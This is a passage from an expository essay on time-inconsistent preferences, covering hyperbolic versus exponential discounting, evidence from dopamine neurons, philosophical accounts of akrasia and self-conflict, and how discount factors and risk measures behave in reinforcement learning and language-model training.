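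In his numerical example, the agent gradually comes to value a day of play every ten days. With η = 1, it keeps to its first plan, playing once and then always working, which is worth 3.20 by its initial preferences. With η = 0, it ignores the past, plays for five days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 2.635 by the same preferences. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. This compromise is worth only slightly less than the first plan because the initial preferences give the distant future little weight.

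### Dopamine neurons with different discount factors

Neuroscientists have looked for learning over several horizons in the brain. The firing of many dopamine neurons resembles the prediction error of temporal-difference learning. These neurons respond strongly to a cue that predicts a reward, and less strongly if the reward comes later.

Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. They recorded 78 midbrain neurons identified as dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria for a usable response. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay grew.

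An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The neurons' discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At the longest delay, a neuron with a discount factor one standard deviation above the average would weight the reward about 20 times as heavily as an average neuron. An earlier study had found hyperbolic discounting in single neurons. Masset and colleagues suspect this was because it measured the response at zero delay with unexpected rewards, which produce unusually large responses.

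The researchers could also use the neurons' combined responses to estimate when the mouse expected the water. For three of the four delays, their estimates were more accurate when they used each neuron's own discount factor rather than a single average one.

In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past until water arrived. The researchers recorded 90 dopamine neurons in 13 mice. As the reward approached, activity rose in 53 neurons, fell in 32 and showed no clear trend in five. Differences in the neurons' discount factors can explain this variety. If the value of the mouse's position grows by 25% at each step, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.8 would register no prediction error, because discounting exactly cancels the growth. A neuron with a higher factor would register an increasingly positive error, and one with a lower factor an increasingly negative error.

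The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks. Neurons with higher discount factors in one task tended to have higher ones in the other (rank correlation 0.45). This suggests that the discount factor is partly a property of the cell, though the correlation is moderate.

Masset and colleagues propose that hyperbolic choices result when the brain combines these exponential signals, but their experiments did not test this, because the mice never chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. The researchers used licking before the water arrived to measure how the animals discounted, and this measure did not correlate with the discount factors of the animals' neurons. How the brain weights the different neurons remains unknown.

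*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025) also reports several horizons, based on 43 dopamine neurons that the researchers identified with light in six mice. Its first author, Margarida Sousa, had developed the underlying model in a doctoral thesis. Sousa (2024) describes a learning program that estimates how likely rewards of different sizes are at different times, whereas ordinary temporal-difference learning keeps only an average. According to the Champalimaud Foundation (2025), where the team worked, the neurons together encode a map of these possible rewards. An agent could apply any discount curve to this map, so the map alone does not determine whether the agent's choices will be consistent.

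*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* found that dopamine signals in the rat striatum have different time horizons in different regions. The signals discounted future rewards at different rates and became faster from the ventral to the dorsolateral part.

### Learning how to weight the horizons

Fedus and colleagues chose the weights on their learners in advance to match a particular hyperbola. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, July 2026) presents an agent that learns the weights from experience and can use different weights in different states.

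The best horizon depends on the task and is not always the longest. Samiei and colleagues give the example of a choice between 10 points immediately and a path that gives 50 points after one step and takes 50 away a step later. With discount factor γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Very impatient agents take the 10 points because they give little weight to the later 50, and very patient agents do so because the loss nearly cancels the gain.

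Their agent has learners with discount factors from 0.5 to 1. Each learner assumes that the whole agent's policy will choose the next action, so they all evaluate the same future behaviour. A small network weights the learners according to the state. The agent trains this network by comparing the weighted value of each state with the reward received plus the undiscounted value of the next state.

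The researchers gave the agent three tasks in a row, each for 4,000 episodes, and repeated the experiment ten times. In the first, the agent had to collect 40 rewards scattered over a grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal worth 40 points while avoiding lava. The third offered eight small rewards worth 4 points in total and a 36-point prize that disappeared after a time limit. When the researchers tested one discount factor at a time, the best effective horizons were 16 to 32 steps for the first task, 32 to 512 for the second and about 128 for the third.

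The agent earned between 36 and 40 points in every run, close to the best results with a single discount factor. In the third task, it always learned to reach the prize but often missed some of the small rewards. In about half of the runs, it also gave most of the weight to discount factors that had done less well on their own. The researchers helped the agent adapt by resetting its exploration and learning rates whenever the task changed and by choosing the learning rates separately for each task.

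Learned weights could prevent the reversal in the running example. An agent that does not discount prefers the 100 points on both day 0 and day 4. The agent with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1 does the same if the patient learner (γ = 0.9) has more than 62.5% of the weight on day 4 and almost any share on day 0. A network that represents day 4 as a distinct state could learn to shift the weight in this way.

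However, the undiscounted target does not guarantee this result. The agent would be consistent if the weighted values matched the target exactly, but a weighted average that includes discounted values is too low whenever rewards are positive and delayed. In the experiments, the agent gave most of the weight to learners that discount. Samiei and colleagues measured how many points the agent collected but not whether it changed its plans.

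## When opposed valuations amount to a conflict

Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner changes preference every day without inner conflict. The hyperbolic agent in the running example also changes its preference, from the 100 points to the 60, but Ainslie regards this kind of change as limited warfare within one person. His work suggests four conditions that turn a change of preference into a conflict.

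### From a change of preference to rival interests

- Exclusion: the agent can have either option but not both. Coffee at breakfast leaves the wine at dinner available, while taking the 60 points on day 4 rules out the 100 on day 5.
- Alternation: the agent prefers each option at some time. The exponential agent with γ = 0.5 can't have both rewards either, but it always prefers the 60.
- Predictability: anyone who knows the agent's discount curve can foresee the switch, and no news about the options causes it.
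- Interference: while the agent still has its earlier preference, it can act to stop itself from following the later one.

The first three match Ainslie's definition of impulsiveness, in which a person temporarily prefers an incompatible option that is poorer by their usual standards, without having learned anything new about its value. Interference matters because people often foresee a change in themselves and don't mind it. A teenager who loves loud parties may expect to prefer quiet evenings at sixty, but would hardly try to force parties on their older self. On day 0, by contrast, the hyperbolic agent would give up as many as 4.7 points to stop itself from getting what it will want on day 4.

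When the same opposition recurs, Ainslie calls the two sides interests, such as a person's interest in getting drunk tonight and their interest in staying sober. *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (Ainslie, 2014) describes interests as purposive processes that no central self coordinates and that survive only if reward sustains them. Each does better if it allows for what the other will do, so they behave like rival agents. In 1980 the economist Thomas Schelling likened a smoker to two people, one who wants to stay healthy and live long and another who loves tobacco. The rivalry is limited because the two sides also agree on a lot. For example, on both day 0 and day 4, the hyperbolic agent prefers either reward to nothing.

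Ainslie (2017) argues that rival options must be valued on a common scale, because even options that never compete directly, such as betting on a poker hand and voting for a candidate, are linked by other choices, such as whether to go to the game or the polling station. A common scale determines which option wins at a given moment, but not which moment's ranking should prevail. The hyperbolic agent ranks the two rewards differently on day 0 and day 4, and neither ranking is a mistake.

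An agent with opposed valuations can also waste resources by undoing its own earlier choices. Suppose the agent spends 4 points on day 0 to lock away the 60-point option, without foreseeing that it will be able to spend more points to open the lock. On day 4 it spends 9 points to open it, because doing so is by then worth 10 to it. It ends with 47 points, although it could have had 60 by never using the lock or 96 by leaving it shut. A fully sophisticated agent would not spend points on a lock that it expected to open. Ainslie notes that nobody has studied whether people change their answers when they learn that someone could use their inconsistency to take money from them repeatedly.

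A preference needs more than a reversal to become a lasting interest. A naive agent always takes the 60 points, so it never gets the 100 it had preferred. If interests survive only through reward, the preference for the 100 should fade, unless making plans is itself rewarding. Interference must therefore succeed at least some of the time.

### Preferences held at different times

One objection is that the agent never holds the two preferences at the same time, so it has merely changed its mind. Philosophers use the word akrasia for acting freely and intentionally against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) explains that this must be a present judgement, since going against a past one is only a change of mind. On a stricter view, rationality makes no demands across time and requires only that people choose what they judge best at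 the moment of choice. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* uses this view to explain why some sequences of choices still seem irrational. On its account, people care about the stories others can plausibly tell about their behaviour, and self-defeating choices make those stories unflattering.

But preferences can conflict without existing at the same time. Two flatmates who work opposite shifts and never meet can still fight over the thermostat, and one of them might put a lock on it. The agent on day 0 and the agent on day 4 can likewise conflict through the options and penalties that one leaves for the other. This reply applies even if the switch is rational, but only if the earlier preference leaves some trace, which a naive agent's plan may not do.

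Ainslie also argues that the two sides can be present together. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin had divided the person into a farsighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and in many later models these take turns in control. For Ainslie, both face the same options at the same time, because a person can see a choice either on its own or as one of a series. In the running example, the agent favours the 60 points if it considers only today's choice, but favours waiting if that choice settles four offers. Similarly, Kurth-Nelson and Redish observe that someone may want to smoke one cigarette and, at the same moment, not want to smoke cigarettes. They infer that valuation has several components, and that the person has to reconcile their results before acting.

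These two answers are compatible, however, because the agent would most like to take the 60 points today and wait on every later occasion. Once it estimates how likely taking the 60 today is to stop it from waiting later, it has a single ranking again. Bundling is therefore weak evidence of a conflict at one moment.

Richard Holton objects to the word "merely", since some changes of mind are themselves weakness of will. Suppose someone decides on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday, knowing that they will feel lazy then. If they broke a leg and didn't run, nobody would call them weak-willed. But if they skip the run out of laziness, they have abandoned a resolution because of the inclination it was meant to defeat. Holton defines weakness of will as this kind of failure, whatever the person thinks best at the time. *What in the world is weakness of will?* agrees that revising a resolution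 too readily differs from acting against one's best judgement, but argues that Holton was rash to claim that the ordinary notion covers only the first.

On Holton's definition, neither the naive nor the sophisticated agent is weak-willed when it takes the 60 points. The naive agent expects no temptation on day 4, so it has a plan but no resolution. The sophisticated agent never forms a plan it expects to break. To be weak-willed in this sense, an agent must foresee the temptation but overestimate its resolve.

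### Acting against present judgement

A more serious objection is that the hyperbolic agent always does what it values most at the time. In 1970 Donald Davidson defined an akratic action by three conditions. The person does it intentionally, believes that they could do something else, and judges that the other action would be better, all things considered. On day 4 the agent takes the 60 points intentionally and could wait, so it meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because it values waiting at only 50.

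R. M. Hare thought that nobody could meet all three. He held that sincerely judging that I ought to do something includes telling myself to do it, and that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command obeys it if they can. People who seem to act against their judgement must therefore be unable to resist, or be repeating a standard they don't really hold. J. L. Austin's example of a college dinner makes this hard to believe. A diner gives in to temptation and takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert that has only one for each person, but does so quite calmly, with no loss of control.

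Davidson allowed for some akrasia by separating two judgements. A detective can think that the evidence as a whole points to one suspect without yet concluding that the suspect is guilty. In the same way, a person can think that their reasons favour stopping without concluding that it is better to stop, and so carry on. Michael Bratman replied with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine and keeps drinking even though he has concluded, and says outright, that it would be best to abstain.

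An agent that always takes the option with the highest discounted reward behaves as Hare thought everyone does, because it has no judgement separate from its valuation. To be akratic, it would need a second measure, such as the person's own assessment of what they desire in Alfred Mele's account. Mele holds that the strength of a desire may not match this assessment, and that rewards that seem close can move people more than they think the rewards deserve.

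Suppose that discounted values measure only how strongly options motivate the agent, and that the agent judges options by their undiscounted points. On day 4 the hyperbolic agent takes the 60 points while judging the 100 to be better, which is akrasia. The exponential agent with γ = 0.5 does the same, even though its preference never reverses. An agent can therefore have either akrasia or preference reversal without the other.

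It is best to accept this objection. Without a second measure, the hyperbolic agent is not akratic, but conflict over time doesn't require akrasia. Ainslie measures impulsiveness against the person's usual standards, which may differ from their judgement at the moment of choice. Some people may have both problems. Nick Heather argues that addicts consistently act against their present judgement as well as their earlier resolutions.

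There may be other ways to be in conflict at a single moment. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) proposes that a person can hold two best judgements at once, each based on a different conception of themselves, and can rationally act on the less comprehensive one. Such a person has two final rankings at the same moment, while an agent that compares everything on one scale has only one.

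### Parts of a person or points on a curve

In a review of *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures points out that the title also refers to Ainslie's breaking the will down into its parts. Critics doubt that these parts exist. A single hyperbolic curve produces all the agent's valuations in the running example, so saying that one interest favours the 60 points and another the 100 may add nothing.

Several commentaries from 2005 develop this doubt. *The will* (2005) accepts that a commitment gets some of its force from what present action predicts, but argues that this doesn't depend on the analogy with bargaining between people. It finds the idea of a competition between interests or momentary selves unconvincing. Ross and Spurrett (2005), in *Behavioral (pico)economics and the brain sciences*, think that particular parts of the brain may well estimate value, but that interests are less likely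 to be located in particular parts. *Problems with internalization* (2005) warns that Ainslie's theory becomes harder to test when it takes concepts whose meaning lies in visible behaviour and its consequences and applies them inside the person.

In *Intention isn't indivisible*, Ainslie and Gault (1997) had already answered a similar charge from Howard Rachlin. They deny that the bargaining model requires interacting parts within the person, and argue that it explains features of ordinary self-control that Rachlin's theory does not predict. In *A bazaar of opinions mostly fit within picoeconomics*, a reply to the 2005 commentaries, Ainslie (2005) reported that he could fit the mechanisms of self-control that commentators had specified into his framework. But a framework that can accommodate every mechanism is hard to test.

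If interests aren't parts of the agent, Ainslie's claim is about incentives, and it still involves more than the discount curve. The naive and sophisticated agents have the same curve, but only the sophisticated one would take 14 points on day 0 to avoid the later choice. Predicting this requires knowing what the agent on day 0 expects the agent on day 4 to do, as with two players in a game.

Momentary agents are enough for that. *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control* (Gold, 2013) describes how decision theory explains weakness of will as a conflict of incentives between such agents. The notion of an interest adds that the opposition recurs. If the offer in the running example comes every four days, the agent spends three and a half days of each cycle favouring the wait for the next 100 points, and half a day favouring the next 60. "An interest in waiting" is a convenient name for this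 pattern and need not refer to a separate process inside the agent.

### Six agents

The conditions give different results for six agents that face the choice between 60 points on day 4 and 100 on day 5.

| Agent | Prefers each option at some time | Switches without new information | Acts against its later preference | Conflict over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | No | No | No | No |
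| Naive hyperbolic, k = 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Sophisticated hyperbolic, k = 1, pays to bind itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Averages two estimates, γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 | No | No | No | No |
| Someone changes its γ from 0.9 to 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Only if warned | Disputed |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9, learns that the later reward has shrunk to 60 | Yes | No | No | No |

The verdicts on the exponential agent, the agent that binds itself and the agent that learns something new should be uncontroversial. The agent that learns something new switches because 60 points a day later are worth only 54 to it. On day 0 it would have approved of switching after such news, so it had no reason to give up the option.

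The sophisticated agent's payment is hard to explain without opposed preferences, even for someone who thinks the agent is never akratic. But the agent's earlier preference may still be wrong. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who thinks it best to finish a doctorate in chemistry and dismisses her growing unhappiness, although she has very good reasons to leave. If Emily had bound herself to stay, her earlier preference would have prevailed even though it was mistaken.

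The naive agent's opposition to itself is one-sided, because on day 0 it does nothing to block a preference it doesn't foresee. But if the 100 points were the default, it would give up as many as 10 points on day 4 to cancel its earlier plan. Whether this counts as a conflict depends on whether a conflict requires both sides to act.

Whether the agent with two estimates is in conflict depends on what counts as a desire. On day 4, the patient estimate is 60 for the earlier reward and 90 for the later one, while the impatient estimate is 60 and 50. The averages are 60 and 70, so the agent prefers to wait, as it does on every earlier day. It therefore never changes its plan, even though the estimates always disagree. If a desire is whatever moves the whole agent, the agent has only one here, and the two estimates are just inputs to it. If each estimate is itself a desire, the agent is always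 in conflict, though it is consistent over time.

Whether the estimates conflict may also depend on how they are produced. Kurth-Nelson and Redish describe two possible sources of preference reversal. One is a single habit-learning system that uses several discount rates and does not anticipate what is coming. The other is separate systems, for example one that plans ahead and another that reacts automatically to a reward that is close. The planning system could predict the automatic one's response and remove the tempting option in advance, which looks much more like a conflict than averaging does.

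Theories of desire also differ on akrasia. *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, which builds on a theory by Schroeder, replaces beliefs and desires with reward, meaning how desirable something is in itself, and value, meaning the total future reward that an agent can expect from a state. An agent that takes the 60 points on day 4 chooses the smaller reward but the higher discounted value. It acts against its better judgement only if that judgement follows reward rather than value. Ainslie defines reward as whatever makes the behaviour it follows more likely to recur, which leaves less room for a gap between reward and value. He discusses experiments in which rats and patients worked hard to stimulate parts of their own brains without showing or reporting pleasure. Some researchers conclude that wanting can operate separately from reward, but Ainslie asks how a wanted option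 could then compete with other options.

The agent with the altered discount factor raises a different question, about which desires belong to it. If it knew on day 0 that someone would lower its γ, it would give up to 19.7 points to prevent the change. After the change, it would give up to 10 points on day 4 to keep the 60-point option. The sophisticated agent has the same opposed incentives, but they come from its own discount curve rather than outside interference. Philosophers who worry about Mele's account point out that someone who is horrified to be driven to act by an alien urge seems compelled rather than weak. The altered agent isn't compelled in that way, because by day 4 it no longer has a preference for the 100 points for the change to override.

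## Whether a fixed exponential discount rules out self-conflict

Designers usually train reinforcement learning agents on an exponentially discounted sum of rewards, which suggests an argument that these agents cannot conflict with themselves over time. Strotz proved that exponential discounting never reverses the order of two rewards on fixed dates. An agent that maximises an exponentially discounted sum will therefore judge the same plan best every day, so its later choices will never conflict with its earlier plans.

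The argument needs five premises:

1. A single discount factor applies at all times and to every reward.
2. The agent maximises the expected value of the discounted sum.
3. The agent plans as far ahead as the sum reaches.
4. Training really does optimise this sum.
5. The trained agent's own preferences match the training objective.

Each premise can fail, but the result is not always a conflict. The result may be a foreseeable reversal, as with the hyperbolic agent, which could predict on day 0 that it would switch and has a reason to prevent it. The agent may also make an error, doing something that is bad by the standards it holds on every day, or people may change its preferences from outside.

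### A discount factor that changes

The agent whose γ falls from 0.9 on day 0 to 0.5 on day 4 plans to wait for the 100 points but then takes the 60, even though its discount curve is exponential on both days. With these rewards, any fall in γ from above 0.6 to below it causes the same reversal.

*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) studies agents whose exponential discount factor changes over time. In one example, an agent can have 100 points at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At the start, its factor is 0.95, so it values the options at 85.7 and 89.6 and plans to wait. If the factor has dropped to 0.75 one step later, the values are 56.3 and 46.4, and the agent abandons the plan. Unlike a hyperbolic agent, which keeps the same discount function over time but discounts some steps of delay more than others, this agent discounts every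 step equally at any given time but changes its factor as time passes.

Gan and colleagues assume that the agent knows its later discount factors, and they look for an equilibrium policy. In one of their cases, the first self has a factor of 0.1 and all later selves have 0.8. An agent that always had a factor of 0.1 would stay in the starting state, and one that always had 0.8 would move to a second state. The first self does neither, because if it stayed, the next self would make a move that gives no points at that step. Instead, it takes 4 points immediately and goes to a third state, which gives 3 points at every step from then on.

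They prove that if the discount factor converges to a value at which there is only one best policy, there is an equilibrium in which all selves after some date follow the same policy. But working out how the first self should act is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time, whereas with a constant factor, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

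An agent that knows its schedule of discount factors can foresee its preference reversal. If an engineer changes the factor without warning while the agent is carrying out a plan, the change comes from outside the agent. Changing the factor between training episodes need not cause conflict, because none of the agent's plans spans the change and the trained agent has only the last factor.

An agent can also have a separate, constant discount factor for each kind of reward, like the person who chose between work and play. Its preference reversals are predictable because the factors never change. By Pitis's theorem, the agent cannot in general avoid this inconsistency without a shared factor or some memory of the past.

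### Objectives that penalise risk

The Bellman equation relies on the property that today's expected value is the average of the values the agent might expect tomorrow. Many measures of risk lack this property. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem*, explain that investors who penalise variance are inconsistent over time because the property fails. *Who Are I* (2021) describes every model that trades off mean against variance as inherently time-inconsistent.

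Self-conflict can happen without any discounting. Suppose an agent scores a plan by its expected points minus 0.05 times their variance. It will receive 40 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it wins, it can also take 10 extra points. Before the toss, a plan to take the extra points is a gamble between 50 points and 0, which scores 25 − 31.25 = −6.25. A plan to refuse them scores 20 − 20 = 0, so the agent plans to refuse. Once it has won, no variance remains, so it takes the extra points. It reverses its plan even though the plan was made for the case in which it won.

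Discounting adds another source of inconsistency. Suppose the agent in the running example has γ = 0.9, and the later reward is a gamble with equal chances of paying 200 points or nothing on day 5. The agent subtracts 0.005 times the variance of the discounted reward.

| Day of choice | 60 points on day 4 | Gamble, discounted average | Penalty for variance | Gamble after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
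| 0 | 39.4 | 59.0 | 17.4 | 41.6 |
| 2 | 48.6 | 72.9 | 26.6 | 46.3 |
| 4 | 60 | 90 | 40.5 | 49.5 |

The agent plans on day 0 to gamble, but by day 2 it prefers the certain 60 points, even though it has learned nothing new about the gamble. As the gamble approaches, its average grows by 11% a day, while its variance grows by 23% because variance depends on the square of the stakes. The agent can foresee this reversal, and on day 0 it would give up 2.2 points to remove the 60-point option. Without the variance penalty, it would always prefer the gamble.

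Osogami (2012), in *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost*, found a similar reversal with a different measure. The entropic risk of a cost C is (1/θ) ln E[e^(θC)], which gives extra weight to large costs when θ is positive. Osogami's decision-maker has a discount factor of 0.92 a year and θ = 0.001 per dollar, and must accept either a 30% chance of paying $1,000 in a year or a 10% chance of paying $2,000 in two years. Today the entropic risks are $373 and $367, so the decision-maker accepts the second. Just before the first payment would be due, when nobody yet knows whether either payment will be necessary, the risks are just over $415 and $425, so the first now looks better. Someone who minimised the expected discounted cost would choose the second both times.

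Without discounting, entropic risk is time consistent. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), under fairly general assumptions it is the only time-consistent measure among those that depend solely on the probabilities of the outcomes. Entropic risk measures include the plain average and the worst case as their two limits. Only these two are also "coherent", which requires, among other things, that doubling every stake doubles the risk.

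A designer can make a discounting agent risk-averse by having it apply a risk measure at each step. The agent first assesses the risk in the next step's value, then discounts the result. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) proves that such an agent has an optimal policy that never changes. It uses an example that Stratton Jaquette published in 1976 to compare this method with applying the measure once to the whole discounted sum of rewards.

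At every second step, Jaquette's agent chooses between two gambles. The bold one is worth 0 or 4 with equal chances, and the cautious one is worth 1 with a probability of 90% and 5 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.5 per step. An agent that applies the entropic risk measure step by step, with θ = 1, always chooses the cautious gamble. If it applies the measure to the whole discounted sum, its best plan is to choose the cautious gamble now and the bold one every time after that. This is because discounting shrinks the next choice's payoffs to a quarter of their size, and the agent is nearly risk-neutral about small gambles. When the next choice comes and the agent recalculates, the payoffs are back to full size, so it chooses the cautious gamble again and still plans to choose the bold one later.

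The agent could keep to its first plan by tracking how much time has passed, as the risk-sensitive agents of Moghimi and colleagues do. Its policy must then depend on the elapsed time. *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) gives numerical examples of this dependence and calls it intrinsic to discounted risk-sensitive control.

Attitudes to risk can also depend on circumstances, as when an investor becomes more cautious after making money. *Here, there and everywhere* (2026) examines agents that reset a preference parameter whenever their state changes. Such an agent's successive selves have different objectives even if it discounts exponentially. An agent that knows how its caution depends on its state can foresee the resulting preference reversals.

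### Planning that stops short

An agent may have a consistent objective but be unable to look far enough ahead to evaluate it. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.9 searches only four days ahead. Like the agent with a rolling window, it plans on day 0 to take the 60 points but decides on day 1 to wait.

The first plan was an error, because waiting was better by the agent's objective even on day 0. If the agent had known about its limited search, it would have had no reason to prevent the change. The rolling-window agent's window was part of its objective, so that agent did have different objectives at different times.

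Programs that search a limited distance often add an estimate of the value of later rewards. If the estimate is exact, the limit does no harm. On day 0 the agent could search as far as day 4, where waiting for the 100 points is worth 90. Discounting 90 over four days gives 59.0, the same as a full search. If the agent estimated the 90 at 50, it would calculate 32.8 and wrongly plan to take the 60. Even without an estimate, an exponential agent with a long search loses little under Lattimore and Hutter's regret bound, because rewards beyond the limit have little weight.

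### Training that optimises something else

Many learning programs adjust the agent's policy directly. After some experience, they change the policy's parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, for example) slightly in the direction that most increases the objective, called the policy gradient. For a discounted sum of rewards, the gradient is a sum with one term for each step t. Each term contains the value of the chosen action, discounted from step t, and a further factor of γ^t, because rewards from step t onward count for less when measured from the start.

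In practice, programs usually leave out this γ^t. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight algorithms from a popular code library and found that all eight omitted it. Only one of the accompanying papers pointed this out. The omission is useful because, with γ = 0.99, the factor would reduce the weight of a decision at step 1,000 to about 0.00004, and the program would learn almost nothing from it.

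But the resulting update may not be the gradient of any function, including the discounted sum. Nota and Thomas prove that for every γ below 1 there is a task where this happens. In their example, an agent makes two decisions and earns a point only if it chooses the first action both times. Making that choice more likely at either decision increases the update towards it at the other. If the update were the gradient of some function, these two effects would have to be equal, but here one is γ times the other.

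They also construct a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent must choose action A with the same probability p in every state. At the first decision, A gains 1 point and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 points and later gains 100, while B gains 2 and later loses 100. With γ = 0, the first decision pushes the policy towards A with a strength of 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it towards B with a strength of 4p(1 − p), so the agent learns to choose B every time. It then totals −99 points, whereas always choosing A would total 99. B is also worse on the reward from the first decision, which is all that counts at γ = 0. Including γ^t would have given the second decision no weight, and the agent would have learned to choose A. Nota and Thomas report that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 and higher.

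This agent performs terribly, but it is not in conflict with itself over time. Without γ^t, the update still judges each decision by exponential discounting from that moment, so leaving out γ^t can cause errors but does not by itself create a foreseeable reversal. The agent performs badly because one parameter has to serve every state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, under standard assumptions, the uncorrected update still reaches the optimal discounted value if the policy has separate parameters for each state.

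Later work suggests the omission is less serious when γ is close to 1. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, treats the update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted sum, with an error of at most a constant times 1 − γ. The usual guarantees hold again if γ rises towards 1 at a suitable rate as the learning steps get smaller. Wang and colleagues likewise find that the difference from the correct discounted update shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues restored the missing factor in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and found that the uncorrected version did better in some tasks.

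In October 2026, Nota and Thomas revised their paper to clarify its limits. Their theorem concerns the simple update described above and does not directly cover complete algorithms that reuse old experience, add a reward for randomness or transform the gradient in other ways. When γ = 1, the missing factor equals 1, so the problem disappears.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) raises a different difficulty for tasks that never end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. A policy normally counts as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if a program can choose the action for each state separately. Large problems have too many states for this, so the program uses an approximation, such as a neural network, that can represent only some policies. Suppose one of these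 policies has values of 10 and 4 in two states, and another has values of 6 and 8. Neither is better in both states, so there may be no optimal policy for the program to learn.

A designer could rank policies by their average value over the states. Giving the starting state all the weight makes little sense if the agent may never return to it. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each state by the share of time the policy spends there, and show that

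average discounted value = average reward per step / (1 − γ)

The discount factor then has no effect on which policy ranks first, so the paper recommends maximising the average reward directly. Ordinary algorithms instead choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state, and γ does affect that choice. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can have 1 point immediately or 2 points after five steps, and which it chooses depends on γ.

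Every task has a critical value of γ above which the optimal discounted policy also maximises average reward. Naik and colleagues object that designers don't know this value in advance and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) nevertheless uses a discounted approximation, because the discounted solution is nearly optimal for average reward when γ is close enough to 1. By contrast, *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites the objection as a reason to avoid discounting in endless tasks, and *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites it to defend its average-reward objective.

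An agent that has no best policy to learn may settle on a poor compromise, but this too is an error. Different policies are best in the two states only because the agent's policy is limited and cannot set the action in each state separately. If it could, a single policy would be best in both.

### From the training objective to the agent's preferences

An agent that does exactly what an exponential discounter would do in every training situation may still have other preferences that only show in new situations. For example, a designer might train an agent with γ = 0.9 on the running example until it always waits for the 100 points. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.5 would also always wait, so the training could have produced either.

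The two agents differ if the later reward is 80 points. The exponential agent still waits. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent values the options at 20 and 22.9, so it plans to wait. But on day 4 it values them at 60 and 53.3, so it takes the 60 points. Training on many pairs of rewards would distinguish the two agents better, but only if the rewards and delays varied enough.

The link between the training discount and the model's preferences is weaker still for language models. In reinforcement learning, each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes is usually one step, and the reward often comes only at the end, for example after a program has checked the answer. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, which means they do not discount. The sum of rewards still stays finite because every answer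 ends. The companies behind the leading models may use other settings.

With a lower γ, the reward for a correct answer would depend on the answer's length. At γ = 0.98, a reward at the end of a 100-token answer has 13.5% of its full weight when seen from the first token, and one at the end of a 200-token answer has 1.8%. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) considers starting with a lower γ and raising it to 1 during training, but rejects this as impractical because it would suppress the reward the model is supposed to learn from.

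Some programs contain a γ below 1 that does not discount the final reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that several implementations use a factor slightly below 1 when they estimate how much each token contributed to the result. This makes the estimates less noisy. Anyone who found this factor in a program's settings could easily mistake it for a measure of how impatient the model is.

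There are real exceptions to γ = 1, though the discount seems mainly to teach the model to be brief:

- *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used γ = 0.98 with PPO. The model solved 88.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 87.1% at γ = 1.
- *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained four models with and without discounting. The discounted models gave shorter answers and were about as accurate on average. Discounting too steeply made answers shorter still, at the expense of accuracy.
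- *GEM* (2025) had a model guess a number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess about whether the number was higher or lower. Here a step was one guess. Lower values of γ led the model to use fewer guesses, close to the 5.6 or so that the best strategy needs.
- *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) uses a factor that varies from token to token and is lower where the model is less certain what to write next. Tokens that follow many uncertain ones then have less influence on what the model learns.

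None of these discounts is based on calendar time. A factor of 0.98 per token halves the weight of a reward every 34 tokens, which a model might write in a second. If rewards lost half their weight every second of calendar time, tomorrow's rewards would be almost worthless. But the discount depends only on the number of tokens, so it is the same whether a user replies after a minute or after a month. Discounting per token therefore gives the model a reason to finish in fewer tokens, but no direct reason to prefer money today to money next year.

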